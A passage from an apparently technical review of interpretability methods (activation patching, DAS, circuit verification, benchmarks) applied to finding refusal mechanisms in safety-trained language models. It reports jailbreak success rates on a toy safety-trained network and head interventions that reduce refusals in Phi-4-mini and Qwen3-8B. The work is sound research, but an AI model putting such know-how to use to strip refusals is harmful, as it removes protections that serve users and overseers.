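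Some "backup" heads seem to contribute even when the name movers are present. Wang and colleagues had singled out four backup heads that behave much like name movers, and three of these had about the same effect with or without the name movers.

Breaking components one at a time (noising) ranked these four heads between 15th and 128th out of 144, while restoring components one at a time (denoising) ranked them between 4th and 12th. But denoising can miss other heads. Nine early heads help detect the repeated name and pass that information on. In a corrupted sentence with three unrelated names, they have no repetition to detect, and the later heads cannot use the signal. Denoising put only one of the nine among the top 26 heads, whereas noising put all nine there.

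Measuring both effects takes little extra work, and a large gap between them is a sign that the result depends on the state of other components. The gap shrinks when the two prompts are very similar. On a subject–verb agreement task, where the prompts differ by a single word, the two rankings of heads had a correlation of 0.996. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 medium, with unrelated names in the corrupted sentence, the correlation was 0.15. But more similar prompts can hide part of the mechanism. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues only swapped the two names, the rankings nearly agreed, and noising ranked all four "induction" heads, which help detect the repetition, outside the top 26.

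Ablating a group of attention heads can have a smaller effect than ablating only some of them. Ablating the 26 heads of the indirect-object circuit lowered the logit difference by about 4.8, but ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads help when the circuit is intact but push the model towards the wrong name when the circuit is ablated.

If a model still refuses after a researcher ablates some heads, those heads may be irrelevant to refusal, or other heads may have taken over their role. The researcher would have to ablate the suspected backups as well to find out. If refusals disappear, the remaining heads may be doing something they would not do in the intact model.

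### Several explanations for one behaviour

A network can contain many circuits that reproduce the same behaviour. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network had only two hidden layers of three neurons each, so they could try every possible circuit. They found 85 circuits that, when run on their own, gave the right answer on every test input.

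On average, each circuit's activations were consistent with 535.8 interpretations of which logic gates its neurons might be computing. Many of these interpretations describe different algorithms. For example, a network could compute XOR by checking that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true. It could also check for the first input without the second, check for the second without the first, and accept either result. Both methods always give the same answer, so we can't tell from the network's outputs alone which one it uses.

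When Méloux and colleagues widened a network's hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. The median fell when they trained one network on up to four logic gates at once, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. A language model has to fit a huge number of tasks into its weights, so it may also have fewer alternative interpretations, but nobody can enumerate its circuits to check. Choosing the smallest circuit did not narrow the interpretations to one in these experiments.

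Méloux and colleagues discuss the pragmatic view that an explanation is good enough if it predicts the model's behaviour and lets people control it, even if other explanations would do equally well. This seems right for someone who only wants a way to switch refusal off. But the claim that a model has one distinct refusal module is about the model's structure, and finding one circuit that works does not rule out others.

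Circuits can also differ less than they appear to. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared copying circuits for common and rare tokens, and their checks suggest that much of the variation in edges was noise from the search. Of the edges that appeared specific to one frequency band, only 1–2% turned up in all three searches on that band, compared with 57–82% of the edges that all conditions shared. Adding the "specific" edges to the shared ones also helped 81–97% as much on other bands as on the band they came from.

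Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether this method would miss a real difference by training small transformers on a task with two rules, one that required copying from the prompt and another that required a memorised answer. In six of these models, direct ablations confirmed that the rules used different groups of components, and the method detected the difference.

The two papers are compatible because many lists of edges can describe one mechanism while researchers remain unsure which algorithm it carries out. Comparing lists of components is therefore not enough for the stability test, and a researcher should also run each circuit on the other's data. The same applies to searches for a safety region among the weights. Bayat Makou and colleagues also recommend repeating the search and keeping the edges that most runs select, which raised their circuits' accuracy by about five percentage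 points.

### Patching part of an activation

So far, each patch has replaced a component's whole output. Researchers often want to be more precise, because a single head or layer may carry several kinds of information. They therefore patch along one direction in the activation, leaving everything at right angles to it alone. If $h_A$ and $h_B$ are the activations on two prompts and $v$ is a direction of length 1, the patched activation is

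$$h_B + \big(v^{\top} h_A - v^{\top} h_B\big)\, v.$$

Makelov, Lange and Nanda showed how this can go wrong in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023). Suppose an activation is (2, 0) on prompt A and (0, 0) on prompt B. No later layer reads the first coordinate. The second is the same on both prompts, so it carries no information about which prompt the model is processing, but later layers would respond if it changed. Replacing one whole activation with the other has no effect on the output, because only the unread coordinate changes.

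Patching along the diagonal, $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, turns (0, 0) into (1, 1). This changes the output because the second coordinate has moved from 0 to 1. The patch has let a difference that the model ignores switch on a pathway that it wasn't using, which Makelov and colleagues call a dormant pathway. The changed output makes the diagonal falsely appear to store the difference between the prompts.

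In GPT-2 small, patching along one direction in an MLP layer seemed to change the model's information about the position of the names, even though that layer contributes almost nothing to the indirect-object circuit. The direction came from distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses gradient descent to look for a direction that produces the desired output when patched. A method that optimises for an effect can easily find a dormant pathway, one the model does not normally use. MLP layers are especially prone to this because they contain many directions that never reach the output.

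In the example, the model may instead use both the diagonal and the direction at right angles to it, with effects that normally cancel out. Makelov and colleagues doubt that this explains every case. Their results suggest that a direction of this kind exists in nearly every MLP layer between two components that exchange some information, and it would be odd for a model to store the information in all of those layers only to cancel it. They also found a direction in the same task that passed further tests of its role in the circuit, so patching along a direction can work. They consider such patching safer in the residual stream.

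Wu and colleagues disputed this interpretation in a 2024 reply. According to Méloux and colleagues, Wu's group argued in part that the explanations DAS produces still predict and control the model's behaviour. This supports using DAS as a tool for control, but it doesn't show that the model itself uses the direction.

*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) makes the question easier to test. It addresses a puzzle in published results, where patching a learned direction often changes the output more than patching the whole activation that contains it. On the CausalGym benchmark, the median DAS score was two to three times that of the whole activation. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that when the changes are small enough for the readout to respond roughly linearly, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only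 if the rest pushes the output the opposite way. In the example above, the diagonal moves the second coordinate by +1 and the perpendicular direction moves it by −1, so the total is zero.

The excess came mostly from the usual training objective, which keeps rewarding a larger effect. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained DAS to match the effect of replacing the whole input, most of the excess just before the output disappeared across fourteen models. Inside the network, DAS with the usual objective even found effects at places where patching the whole activation had no significant effect. They recommend reporting the whole-activation effect alongside any learned one. This is directly relevant to refusal, which researchers often describe as a single direction.

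### Activations the model would never produce

In the diagonal example, the model computes (2, 0) on one prompt and (0, 0) on the other, but the patch gives it (1, 1), which it may never produce on any input. Its later layers had no training on such values, so their response may reveal little about how the model normally works. Lan and colleagues warn that corrupting a prompt can also push activations outside their usual range and create spurious effects. Tanyel and Ayvaz cite work by Grant and colleagues (2026) showing that interventions that produce such activations can trigger hidden pathways.

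Taking the replacement activation from a real prompt reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because the patched run then mixes activations from two prompts in a combination that may never occur naturally.

Unnatural interventions can be useful for controlling a model, but they are a reason to distrust some explanations. They also make negative results harder to interpret when the two runs come from different models. Inserting a safety-trained model's activation into its base model might fail because the activation doesn't carry the behaviour, or because it is unlike any activation the base model produces.

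### Choices that change the answer

A patching study involves many choices, and reasonable ones can lead to different conclusions. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that edges specific to one token frequency helped slightly more on that frequency than on others. The difference was statistically significant when they filled the missing parts of the circuit with values from corrupted prompts, but not when they used averages. A study that used only corrupted prompts might have reported a small but real specialisation.

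Miller and colleagues (2024) found that faithfulness scores can be sensitive to the method of ablation and that a good average score can hide failures on individual prompts. Other work has found that gradient-based scores also vary a lot between inputs, so a circuit based on a few dozen prompts may include some components by chance.

A patching result can depend even on the range of the replacement values. Kadu and colleagues compared single patches with joint patches. At first, in 105 of 185 runs, joint patching seemed worse at detecting some interaction. But the single patches had covered a wider range of values, including some beyond those of either prompt. When the researchers gave both methods the same range, the number fell to 9.

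Differences like these can prolong a dispute. Lan and colleagues describe two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism. A third study found that both were partly right but had used methods that made their results impossible to compare.

Attribution patching adds a numerical error to all this, because it estimates the effect of each patch from a gradient. If the patch changes an activation $a$ by $\delta$ and the readout is $M$, the true effect is

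$$M(a + \delta) - M(a) = \nabla M \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta + \text{smaller terms}.$$

Attribution patching keeps only the first term on the right. The second term depends on $H$, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes. For instance, if the readout is $a^2$ and a patch moves $a$ from 1 to 2, the true effect is 3. The gradient at 1 is 2, so attribution patching estimates an effect of 2 and omits the 1 contributed by the second term.

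Zhang and Wang compute this second term with one extra backward pass. They also divide its size by the size of the first estimate to get a reliability score, which is 0.5 in the example, and treat scores above about 0.3 as a warning. In GPT-2 small, one head that detects repeated names had the seventh-largest true effect, but attribution patching ranked it 27th. The head's score was 1.32, well above the warning threshold, and the correction moved it up to 12th.

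If the patch is large, they split it into several smaller steps and correct each one. They measured the average error on the five most important components as a percentage of the range of true effects:

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, indirect object | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect object | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
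| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |

The correction works very well in the first two cases. In Pythia-410M, the patch was so large that a single step overshot and made the estimate much worse. For factual recall, even five steps removed less than a tenth of the error, so anyone studying that task would still have to run the actual patches for the components that matter. At best, the method brings an estimate closer to the true patching effect, which is still subject to self-repair and the other problems above.

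### Editing a fact where it isn't stored

If patching shows where a model stores something, it seems natural that an edit should work best there. Meng and colleagues followed this reasoning. After causal tracing pointed to MLPs in the middle layers, they edited the weights of one of those MLPs to change individual facts. Their rank-one edit adds a simple matrix to a layer's weights so that the layer responds differently to one direction in its input.

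In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested the connection between where a fact appears to be stored and where it can be edited. Makelov and colleagues summarise the result as showing that rank-one editing works whether or not the fact appears to be stored in the edited weights. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence that those weights store the fact.

Dormant pathways may explain why changing an MLP layer can change a model's answer even if that layer didn't store the original fact. Makelov and colleagues show that patching an MLP along one direction is approximately equivalent to a rank-one edit of its weights. Either can activate a pathway that the model wasn't using, and the new signal then overrides whatever the model recalled elsewhere.

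An edit that stops a model from refusing could work by overriding a decision that the model made in other layers, so reversing a behaviour at some layer does not show that the layer produces it. Developers may still be able to change a behaviour without knowing where it comes from, as long as they check what else the edit has changed.

### Circuits with guarantees

Most circuit studies test a finite set of prompts and a few replacement values, so a circuit might fail on an untested prompt or with slightly different values. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) remove this uncertainty for small image classifiers by using neural network verification, which can prove that a network's output stays within certain limits for every input in a continuous region.

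A verifier normally checks one network, so the method joins the full model and a copy of the circuit into one larger network that feeds both the same input. If the verifier can prove that the two outputs never differ by more than a chosen tolerance on a chosen region of inputs, the circuit matches the model to within that tolerance throughout the region. A second version fixes the circuit's input and lets the components outside the circuit take any values the model could produce on inputs in the region, so the result does not depend on one particular choice of replacement values.

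Ordinary circuits did badly on these tests. When Hadad and colleagues searched for circuits by checking sampled inputs, only 46.5% of the results held throughout the region for a network that classifies small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset, and only 9.5% did for TaxiNet, an aviation dataset. Circuits found by setting the missing components to zero or to their averages often failed when those components took other possible values. On CIFAR-10, 46.4% of the zero-based circuits and 33.3% of the average-based ones held up. The verified circuits passed every time and were at most slightly larger.

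The same paper also clarifies what it means for a circuit to be as small as possible. Suppose a model's output is $x_2$, and a circuit computes $x_2 \oplus x_1 \oplus x_1$, where $\oplus$ is XOR. The two copies of $x_1$ cancel. Removing either one breaks the circuit, so a search that tries removing one component at a time will keep both, even though removing them together leaves a smaller circuit that still works. Hadad and colleagues prove that such a search can't miss a smaller circuit in this way if adding components to a working circuit never breaks it. They also give conditions under which their combined guarantees have this property. Ordinary circuits may lack it. In GPT-2 small, whether the 118 heads outside the indirect-object circuit help or hurt depends on which other components are present.

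Finding a circuit with a provable guarantee takes far longer than finding one by sampling. On CIFAR-10, sampling took 0.23 seconds on average, while finding a circuit that was provably faithful across the input region took 2,971 seconds, or about 50 minutes. Finding one that provably held up across the range of replacement values, with its input fixed, took about 90 minutes. Current verifiers can't handle the largest models. A search in GPT-2 small would have about 32,000 edges to consider, and each check would involve a much larger network than the ones tested on CIFAR-10.

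A proof covers only the property the researcher specified. To prove something about refusal, the researcher would first have to define mathematically which inputs count as harmful requests and which outputs count as refusals, and no one has a definition precise enough for that.

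## Tests on networks whose inner structure is known

Researchers can check a circuit-finding method by running it on a network whose circuit they built themselves. They can study fine-tuning in a similar way, by starting from a network whose abilities they chose and looking at what further training adds. Most of these networks are tiny, but they are useful because researchers know the right answer.

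### Planted circuits

The tool Tracr can compile a short program directly into the weights of a transformer. The resulting network has a known circuit, but most of its weights are zero, so a method that works on it may not work on a network that learned from data. For *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) therefore trained more ordinary-looking networks to carry out the same kind of program.

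Gupta and colleagues assigned each step of a program to a component of a new transformer. During training, they replaced the value of one step with its value on another input, did the same to the matching component, and penalised the transformer if its output then differed from the program's. An earlier version of this technique did only this, so components without an assigned step could still affect the output. To prevent this, they also swapped the activations of those components and penalised any change in the output.

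The benchmark has 86 networks, 85 based on compiled programs and one on a simplified version of the indirect-object circuit. In the 16 main networks, every swap on held-out inputs gave the expected result by the end of training. The circuits still aren't completely isolated, because setting components outside them to zero sometimes changed the output, although replacing those components with their averages did not.

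Gupta and colleagues used these networks to compare five methods. ACDC, which removes edges one at a time, recovered the planted circuits significantly better than three of the others. It did about as well as attribution patching with integrated gradients, which averages the gradient over several points between the clean and corrupted values. Plain attribution patching did poorly.

They argue that a method that can't find the circuit in such simple networks won't give faithful results in large ones either. But they found that the gradients in these networks were very small, possibly because they had trained the networks to perfection. Plain attribution patching relies on gradients, so it may have failed for a reason that doesn't apply to ordinary language models.

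### Scoring methods on larger models

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, compared more methods on models with up to 8 billion weights. MIB stands for Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. Nobody knows the true circuits of these models, so the benchmark scores faithfulness instead. Let $f(C_k)$ be the faithfulness of a circuit that contains a fraction $k$ of the model's edges. The score is

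$$\text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\, dk,$$

where CMD stands for circuit-model distance and 0 is best. A method whose circuits kept 90% of the model's performance at every size would score 0.1.

Mueller and colleagues also trained one network with a planted indirect-object circuit. There, the score is the chance that a method ranks a random edge from the circuit above a random edge outside it, so guessing should give about 0.5. These are some of the results for the indirect-object task:

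| Method | Planted circuit (higher is better) | GPT-2 small (CMD) | Qwen-2.5 0.5B (CMD) | Llama-3.1 8B (CMD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching, one edge at a time | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | too slow |
| Attribution patching of edges | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| Same, with gradients averaged over activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
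| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.83 |

Exact patching produced the most faithful circuits in GPT-2 small but did worse than guessing on the planted circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest this may be because the method is so slow that they had to run it on fewer examples, and because it tests each edge alone. ACDC leaves out the edges it has already rejected when it tests the next one, which may partly explain why it did so well on the networks in *InterpBench*.

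Information flow routes, which compares vectors without intervening on the model, showed the opposite pattern, scoring 0.71 on the planted circuit but worse than random on Llama. A method that does well on faithfulness may therefore do poorly at finding the right circuit, and vice versa, although a single planted circuit is weak evidence for this.

Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report newer scores from a competition on the same benchmark. One team averaged the edge scores of four methods. On a second measure, the area under the faithfulness curve, this average scored 2.43 for the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, against 2.30 for exact patching. Scores above 1 mean that the circuits favoured the right name more strongly, on average, than the full model did. Another team discarded edges whose estimated effect changed sign when they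 resampled the data. This gave excellent CMD scores on most tasks, but its 0.45 on multiple-choice questions in Llama was worse than the 0.09 from plain attribution patching. None of the new methods has a score on the planted circuit, so the competition shows progress only in faithfulness.

MIB also tests whether researchers can find a particular variable inside a model's activations. For two-digit addition, Mueller and colleagues guessed that models represent whether to carry the one. In Llama, the best method changed the answer as predicted in 65% of cases at the best layer, and the results for Gemma-2 were no better than chance. Because the variable had not been planted, the researchers could not tell whether these models lack it or represent it in a form that the methods miss.

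### What fine-tuning adds to a known ability

In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) studied fine-tuning in networks with known abilities. They trained a transformer with about three million weights on strings from a formal grammar, a set of rules for generating sequences of symbols. The network also learned five kinds of task, such as counting how often the letter "a" occurs in the last 40 positions. They then fine-tuned it for 10,000 steps to count "b" instead.

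To vary how much practice the network had at counting "b" before fine-tuning, they made 0.1%, 10% or 30% of the counting questions in pretraining about "b". They also varied whether the fine-tuning data contained a shortcut. In some datasets, every string had exactly one more "b" than "a", so the network could keep counting "a" and add one.

Networks with little practice at counting "b" took the shortcut. Jain and colleagues found the same in a network that they had compiled with Tracr to count "a". After fine-tuning on data with the shortcut, it gave the right answer for 98.3% of strings where the shortcut worked and 0.2% of strings where it didn't. They call the small addition that turns an old ability into a new behaviour a "wrapper", and tested for it in three ways:

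- **Pruning.** They removed the neurons whose removal should, judging by the gradients, most improve performance on the old task. After they had removed 5 to 15 neurons, networks that had taken the shortcut at a low learning rate could count "a" again, and got worse at counting "b".
- **Probing.** They trained a linear classifier on the residual stream after each layer. In most settings it could still read off the number of "a"s, even when the network no longer gave that number as its answer.
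- **Retraining.** They fine-tuned the network again, this time to count "a". Networks with plenty of earlier practice at counting "b" regained the old ability within 100 to 1,000 steps, and those with little practice took about 3,000. A comparison network that had first learned to count only "b" took 4,500, and managed it only at the higher learning rate.

The pruning result comes closest to identifying a separable part. It shows that the neurons were necessary for the new behaviour, at least where a shortcut was available. Showing that they were sufficient would require inserting them into the original network. Jain and colleagues chose the neurons for their expected effect on the old task, so pruning them could have raised the score on that task without uncovering the old mechanism. They checked that pruning hadn't simply made the compiled network repeat one common answer.

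By contrast, networks that had often counted "b" in pretraining learned to count it properly even when most of the fine-tuning data contained the shortcut, apparently by strengthening an ability they already had. Fine-tuning can therefore add something like a new part or adjust existing mechanisms, depending on what the network could do beforehand.

The old ability doesn't always survive fine-tuning. Retraining restored it when Jain and colleagues had fine-tuned the compiled network at a learning rate of 0.01, but not when they had used a rate of 0.1.

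They also built a simple version of a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's safety training. The network learned three symbols that all meant "count", two of which appeared only in questions about "a". They then used the third symbol to fine-tune it to count "b". The network then failed to count "a" when asked with the third symbol, but it still counted "a" perfectly when asked with either of the other two, provided that it had counted "b" often enough in pretraining.

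In a more realistic test, Jain and colleagues took a model with 91 million weights that wrote children's stories and fine-tuned it to stop including plot twists. One version of the fine-tuning data left out all stories with twists and paired stories that had none with an instruction to include one. After this training, only 12% of the model's stories had a twist when the prompt asked for one, the same as for a model pretrained without twists. The researchers then retrained both models on stories with twists. After 30 steps, the fine-tuned model included a twist 56% of the time, compared with 31% for the other model, which caught up by 3,000 steps. The fine-tuned model had evidently kept much of what it needed to write twists.

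### Safety training in miniature

In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) designed an artificial version of safety training. Whether a request is harmful often depends on the combination of task and subject. "Design a bomb" is harmful, while "design a cycle" and "provide the history of bombs" are not. To imitate this, the researchers used symbols as tasks and strings from a grammar as subjects. Each task transformed the string in a fixed way, but for certain combinations, which counted as unsafe, the network had to output a "null" symbol that stood for a refusal.

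The tests compared three training methods: supervised fine-tuning on the right responses, DPO, and "unlearning", which rewards the right response and penalises the unsafe one. On ordinary inputs, networks trained with any of the three followed at least 98.6% of safe instructions and gave the null response to at least 99.6% of unsafe ones.

To see what had changed, the researchers looked at the first weight matrix in the MLPs of the last two layers. If $W$ is this matrix before safety training and $\Delta W$ is the change, then the output for an input $x$ is

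$$(W + \Delta W)x = Wx + \Delta W x.$$

The added term $\Delta W x$ was close to zero for safe inputs and much larger for unsafe ones. It also pointed mostly in directions that $W$ could not produce. For example, suppose a layer has two outputs and the old weights always leave the second at zero. If the new weights raise the second output only for unsafe inputs, later layers can use it as a signal to refuse.

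The paper describes this as moving unsafe inputs into the "null space" of the weights, but the researchers measured the *left* null space, which contains the directions at right angles to everything the matrix can output. The ordinary null space is the set of inputs that the matrix turns into zero, so the paper's wording might suggest that the layer ignores unsafe inputs. In this network, $W$ turns 192 numbers into 768, so its outputs fill at most a quarter of the available dimensions, and even a random change would point mostly outside them. The more informative result is that the change made by safety training pointed outside them more than the change made by ordinary fine-tuning did.

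The researchers also scaled the weight change before adding it to the original weights, using $W + \alpha\,\Delta W$. Values of $\alpha$ above 1 made the network trained with supervised fine-tuning more resistant to jailbreaks without much loss on safe inputs. This suggests that the change is fairly selective and that scaling it up can strengthen refusal.

It was also easy to evade. In the network trained with DPO at the higher learning rate, mixing safe and unsafe subjects succeeded 97.2% of the time, and using a task symbol missing from the safety data succeeded 96.1% of the time. Mixing a safe task with an unsafe one succeeded only 31.5% of the time. When an attack succeeded, $\Delta W$ responded about as weakly as it did to safe inputs, and the network carried out the instruction as usual.

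This looks more like an added part than anything in the counting experiments did, but the experiment's design made that outcome likely. The network had never refused anything before safety training, so the training had to teach it a new response. Real base models, by contrast, already refuse many harmful requests. The change may also be spread across the layer, because a matrix that responds strongly to only a few input directions can still alter every weight.

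Jain and colleagues found similar patterns when they compared Llama-2-7B with its chat version. But Meta had not released a version trained only to follow instructions, so they used the base model as the starting point. The difference they measured therefore includes the effects of both instruction training and safety training.

### Networks trained to be separable

Developers can also try to make a network separable from the start. In ordinary training, every example can change every weight. *Gradient Routing* (2024) describes masking gradients so that chosen data update only a chosen region of the network. A mask value of 1 lets the gradient through, and 0 blocks it. The network still computes its output in the usual way.

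A developer could let texts about explosives update only a hundred particular neurons, and plan to delete them later. But the other neurons might learn about explosives from texts that nobody had labelled, and might come to rely on the hundred neurons for unrelated tasks. The developer would still have to delete the hundred neurons and test what the network had forgotten and what else had changed.

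Another approach is to force most weights to be zero during training. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that circuits for simple tasks in such models were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary dense models that predicted text about equally well. Within each sparse model, the circuit was sufficient to do the task on its own. It was also necessary, since ablating it while leaving the rest of the network intact severely damaged performance.

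*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of individual nonzero weights in sparse models have an understandable role, but did not find this in dense models. It also points out that one weight can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each, so even a small circuit may be hard to remove without side effects.

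These models show that a transformer can have compact, separable parts and still predict text reasonably well. They are also evidence against expecting such parts in ordinary models, because the dense models they were compared with had much larger circuits and less interpretable weights. Developers normally train chat models as dense networks, without gradient routing.

### From small networks to large models

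The finding that fine-tuning often leaves old abilities in place carries over best to language models. It would explain why Qi and colleagues could undo most of Llama-2-7B-Chat's safety training so quickly. But a quick return of the old behaviour doesn't show that refusal depended on a few neurons, because in the counting experiments the old ability also came back quickly in networks that had strengthened an existing ability instead of using the shortcut.

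It is much less clear whether a small wrapper would form in a large model. In the small networks, whether one formed depended on the learning rate, the earlier training and whether the data allowed a shortcut. Safety data may well allow shortcuts, such as refusing any request that mentions a weapon, but the data usually also include harmless requests that look dangerous, which make such a rule less useful.

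Each network in *InterpBench* carries out only one algorithm, so these networks can't test selectivity, because they have no second skill that removing the planted circuit could damage. A method that finds every edge of a planted circuit could still, in a chat model, pick out components that many other behaviours need.

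## Searching for a refusal circuit inside safety-trained models

Researchers have no known refusal circuit to check their results against in a chat model, because nobody deliberately put one there. They usually start with pairs of prompts, a harmful one that the model refuses and a similar harmless one that it answers. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) describes the simplest design, in which researchers copy the residual stream at one layer from the harmless run into the harmful run. They then measure the change in the logit difference between the most probable refusal token and the most probable compliance token. This identifies which layers matter, but not which of the dozens of heads and thousands of neurons in a layer are responsible.

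### Four measurements of the same heads

Frank (2026), in *How Alignment Routes*, combined four methods to find the individual attention heads that turn detection of a sensitive topic into a refusal. Frank mainly studied Chinese political censorship in Qwen3-8B, which has 1,152 heads. A typical pair of prompts has one question about what happened at Tiananmen Square in 1989 and another about what happened at the Berlin Wall that year. Qwen3-8B refused only 9 of the 120 sensitive prompts outright and more often gave evasive, slanted or factual answers. Frank tested harmful requests on two smaller models, Phi-4-mini and Gemma-2-2B.

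**Output attribution** measures how strongly each head pushes directly towards a refusal. Let $x_h$ be the vector that head $h$ adds to the residual stream at the end of the prompt, after rescaling. Let $u_t$ be the vector that the output layer uses to score token $t$, $R$ a set of refusal tokens, and $a$ the first meaningful token of the model's answer to the harmless prompt. The head's contribution is

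$$A_h = x_h \cdot \Big( \frac{1}{|R|} \sum_{r \in R} u_r - u_a \Big),$$

and its score is the value of $A_h$ on the sensitive prompt minus the value on the harmless one. This requires no intervention, but it misses any influence that a head has through later heads.

The next two methods use a different readout. Frank had the model answer the harmless control prompt $c$, then measured how improbable that answer was after $c$ and after the sensitive prompt $s$. This loss, $\ell$, is the average negative log probability per token, and it is higher after $s$.

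**Directional intervention** changes a head's output along one direction, the average difference between activations on sensitive and harmless prompts. Frank subtracted five times the head's component along this direction, so a component of 1 became −4. This reverses the signal instead of removing it, and may produce values that the head never outputs in ordinary use.

**Activation interchange** is activation patching in both directions. Writing $h \leftarrow c$ for a run in which head $h$ takes its value from the control prompt, Frank defines

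$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\ell(s) - \ell(s;\, h \leftarrow c)}{\ell(s) - \ell(c)}, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{\ell(c;\, h \leftarrow s) - \ell(c)}{\ell(s) - \ell(c)}.$$

For example, suppose the loss is 3 after the sensitive prompt and 1 after the control. If patching a head lowers the first loss from 3 to 2.9, the head's necessity is 0.1/2, or 5%. As with any patch within one model, a high sufficiency would not mean that the head could make a base model refuse.

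In the last method, **knockout**, Frank set a head's output to zero and measured output attribution again to see whether later heads pushed less towards refusal.

### A gate and its amplifiers

Head 17 in layer 17 of Qwen3-8B ranked low by output attribution, 149th with 24 pairs of prompts and 292nd with 120, but sixth by directional intervention. Frank ran interchange only on the top ten heads in that second ranking, and this head had the strongest combination of necessity (1.13%) and sufficiency (0.34%). The effect is tiny but very unlikely to be chance, since none of 10,000 random reshufflings of the signs in the data gave a result as large.

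Frank calls this head a gate, and the later heads that strengthen its signal amplifiers. Their attention patterns fit this account. On sensitive prompts, the gate attends to the politically sensitive words, while the amplifiers attend mostly to formatting and position tokens. Phi-4-mini and Gemma-2-2B also had a leading candidate for a gate:

| Model | Layer of the gate | Necessity | Sufficiency | Later heads that knockout weakened |
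|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 17 | 1.13% | 0.34% | 5 of 6 |
| Phi-4-mini | 13 | 3.37% | 3.31% | 3 of 5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 13 | 8.45% | 1.34% | 2 of 3 |

In each model, knocking out the gate also made one later head contribute more to refusal. In Phi-4-mini, this was the head that Frank identifies as the top amplifier, which doesn't fit well with the idea that amplifiers pass on the gate's signal, though self-repair might explain it. Frank also compared the Qwen gate with ten random heads at similar depths, using 20 pairs of prompts. Knocking out the gate reduced the later heads' contributions by 10.5% on average, compared with an average of 3.9% for the random heads and 7.7% for the most disruptive of them, so the gate stands out, but not by a wide margin.

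Attention heads are only part of the mechanism. MLPs accounted for about 23% of the direct push towards refusal on varied prompts and about 61% on prompts about a single topic.

Frank screened nine more models, with up to 72 billion weights, but did not run knockouts on them. The best candidates had necessities between 1.0% and 4.7%, and the method could change which candidate ranked first. In a Llama model with 3 billion weights, the leading candidate was in layer 13 when Frank used 16 prompt pairs and in layer 27 when he used 120. In a Llama model with 70 billion weights, two selection methods picked different heads, one in layer 77 and the other in layer 26. These results are weak evidence that a gate is a stable part of chat models in general.

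### Why the model may go on refusing

An automated classifier found that Phi-4-mini refused all 30 harmful requests both before and after the gate was removed. The model refused 28 after an intervention on five heads in the gate's layer, and 18 after an intervention on 26 heads across several layers. Gemma-2-2B refused 29 of 30 even after an intervention on all the selected groups of heads.

Frank then had people score some of Phi's responses without knowing which intervention had produced them:

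| Intervention in Phi-4-mini | Refusals out of 33 |
|---|---|
| None | 33 |
| Gate alone | 32 |
| Five heads in layer 13 | 30 |
| Seven heads in layer 16 | 30 |
| Ten heads across several layers | 8 |
| 26 heads, an older mixed selection | 14 |

Two raters agreed on 194 of the 198 responses. The ten heads had a larger effect than the 26, so the result depends on which heads Frank chose as well as how many. But none of the interventions used a random group of heads for comparison. The raters judged only whether each response was a refusal, so the 25 non-refusals might include damaged text as well as proper answers.

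An internal measure can register a change that is too small to alter the answer. Suppose the first token of a refusal leads the next most likely token by 5 logits, and ten heads each contribute 0.6 to that lead. Removing one head lowers the lead to 4.4, which output attribution would detect, but the model still refuses. Removing all ten puts the refusal token 1 logit behind, and the model starts its reply differently. The loss that Frank used can mislead in another way, because it is computed on one particular harmless answer, which can become more probable while a refusal remains far more probable.

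Frank checked whether another internal measure, movement along a direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts, could predict which responses would change. Its correlation with refusal was 0.43 across all interventions but −0.09 within interventions (95% interval −0.38 to 0.22). The measure helped distinguish strong interventions from weak ones, but there was no sign that it could predict which individual requests the model would stop refusing.

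The gate had a much larger effect in a test of whether it could restore refusal. Frank disguised the 120 harmful requests so that Phi-4-mini no longer refused any of them, then inserted the gate's activation from the undisguised versions. The automated classifier counted 58 refusals, although nobody checked these by hand. Other components may also carry the gate's signal in an ordinary run, much as either of two heads suffices in the toy network. The same test on political prompts in Qwen3-8B restored no refusals, even with the activations of ten heads.

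### Breaking one head at a time

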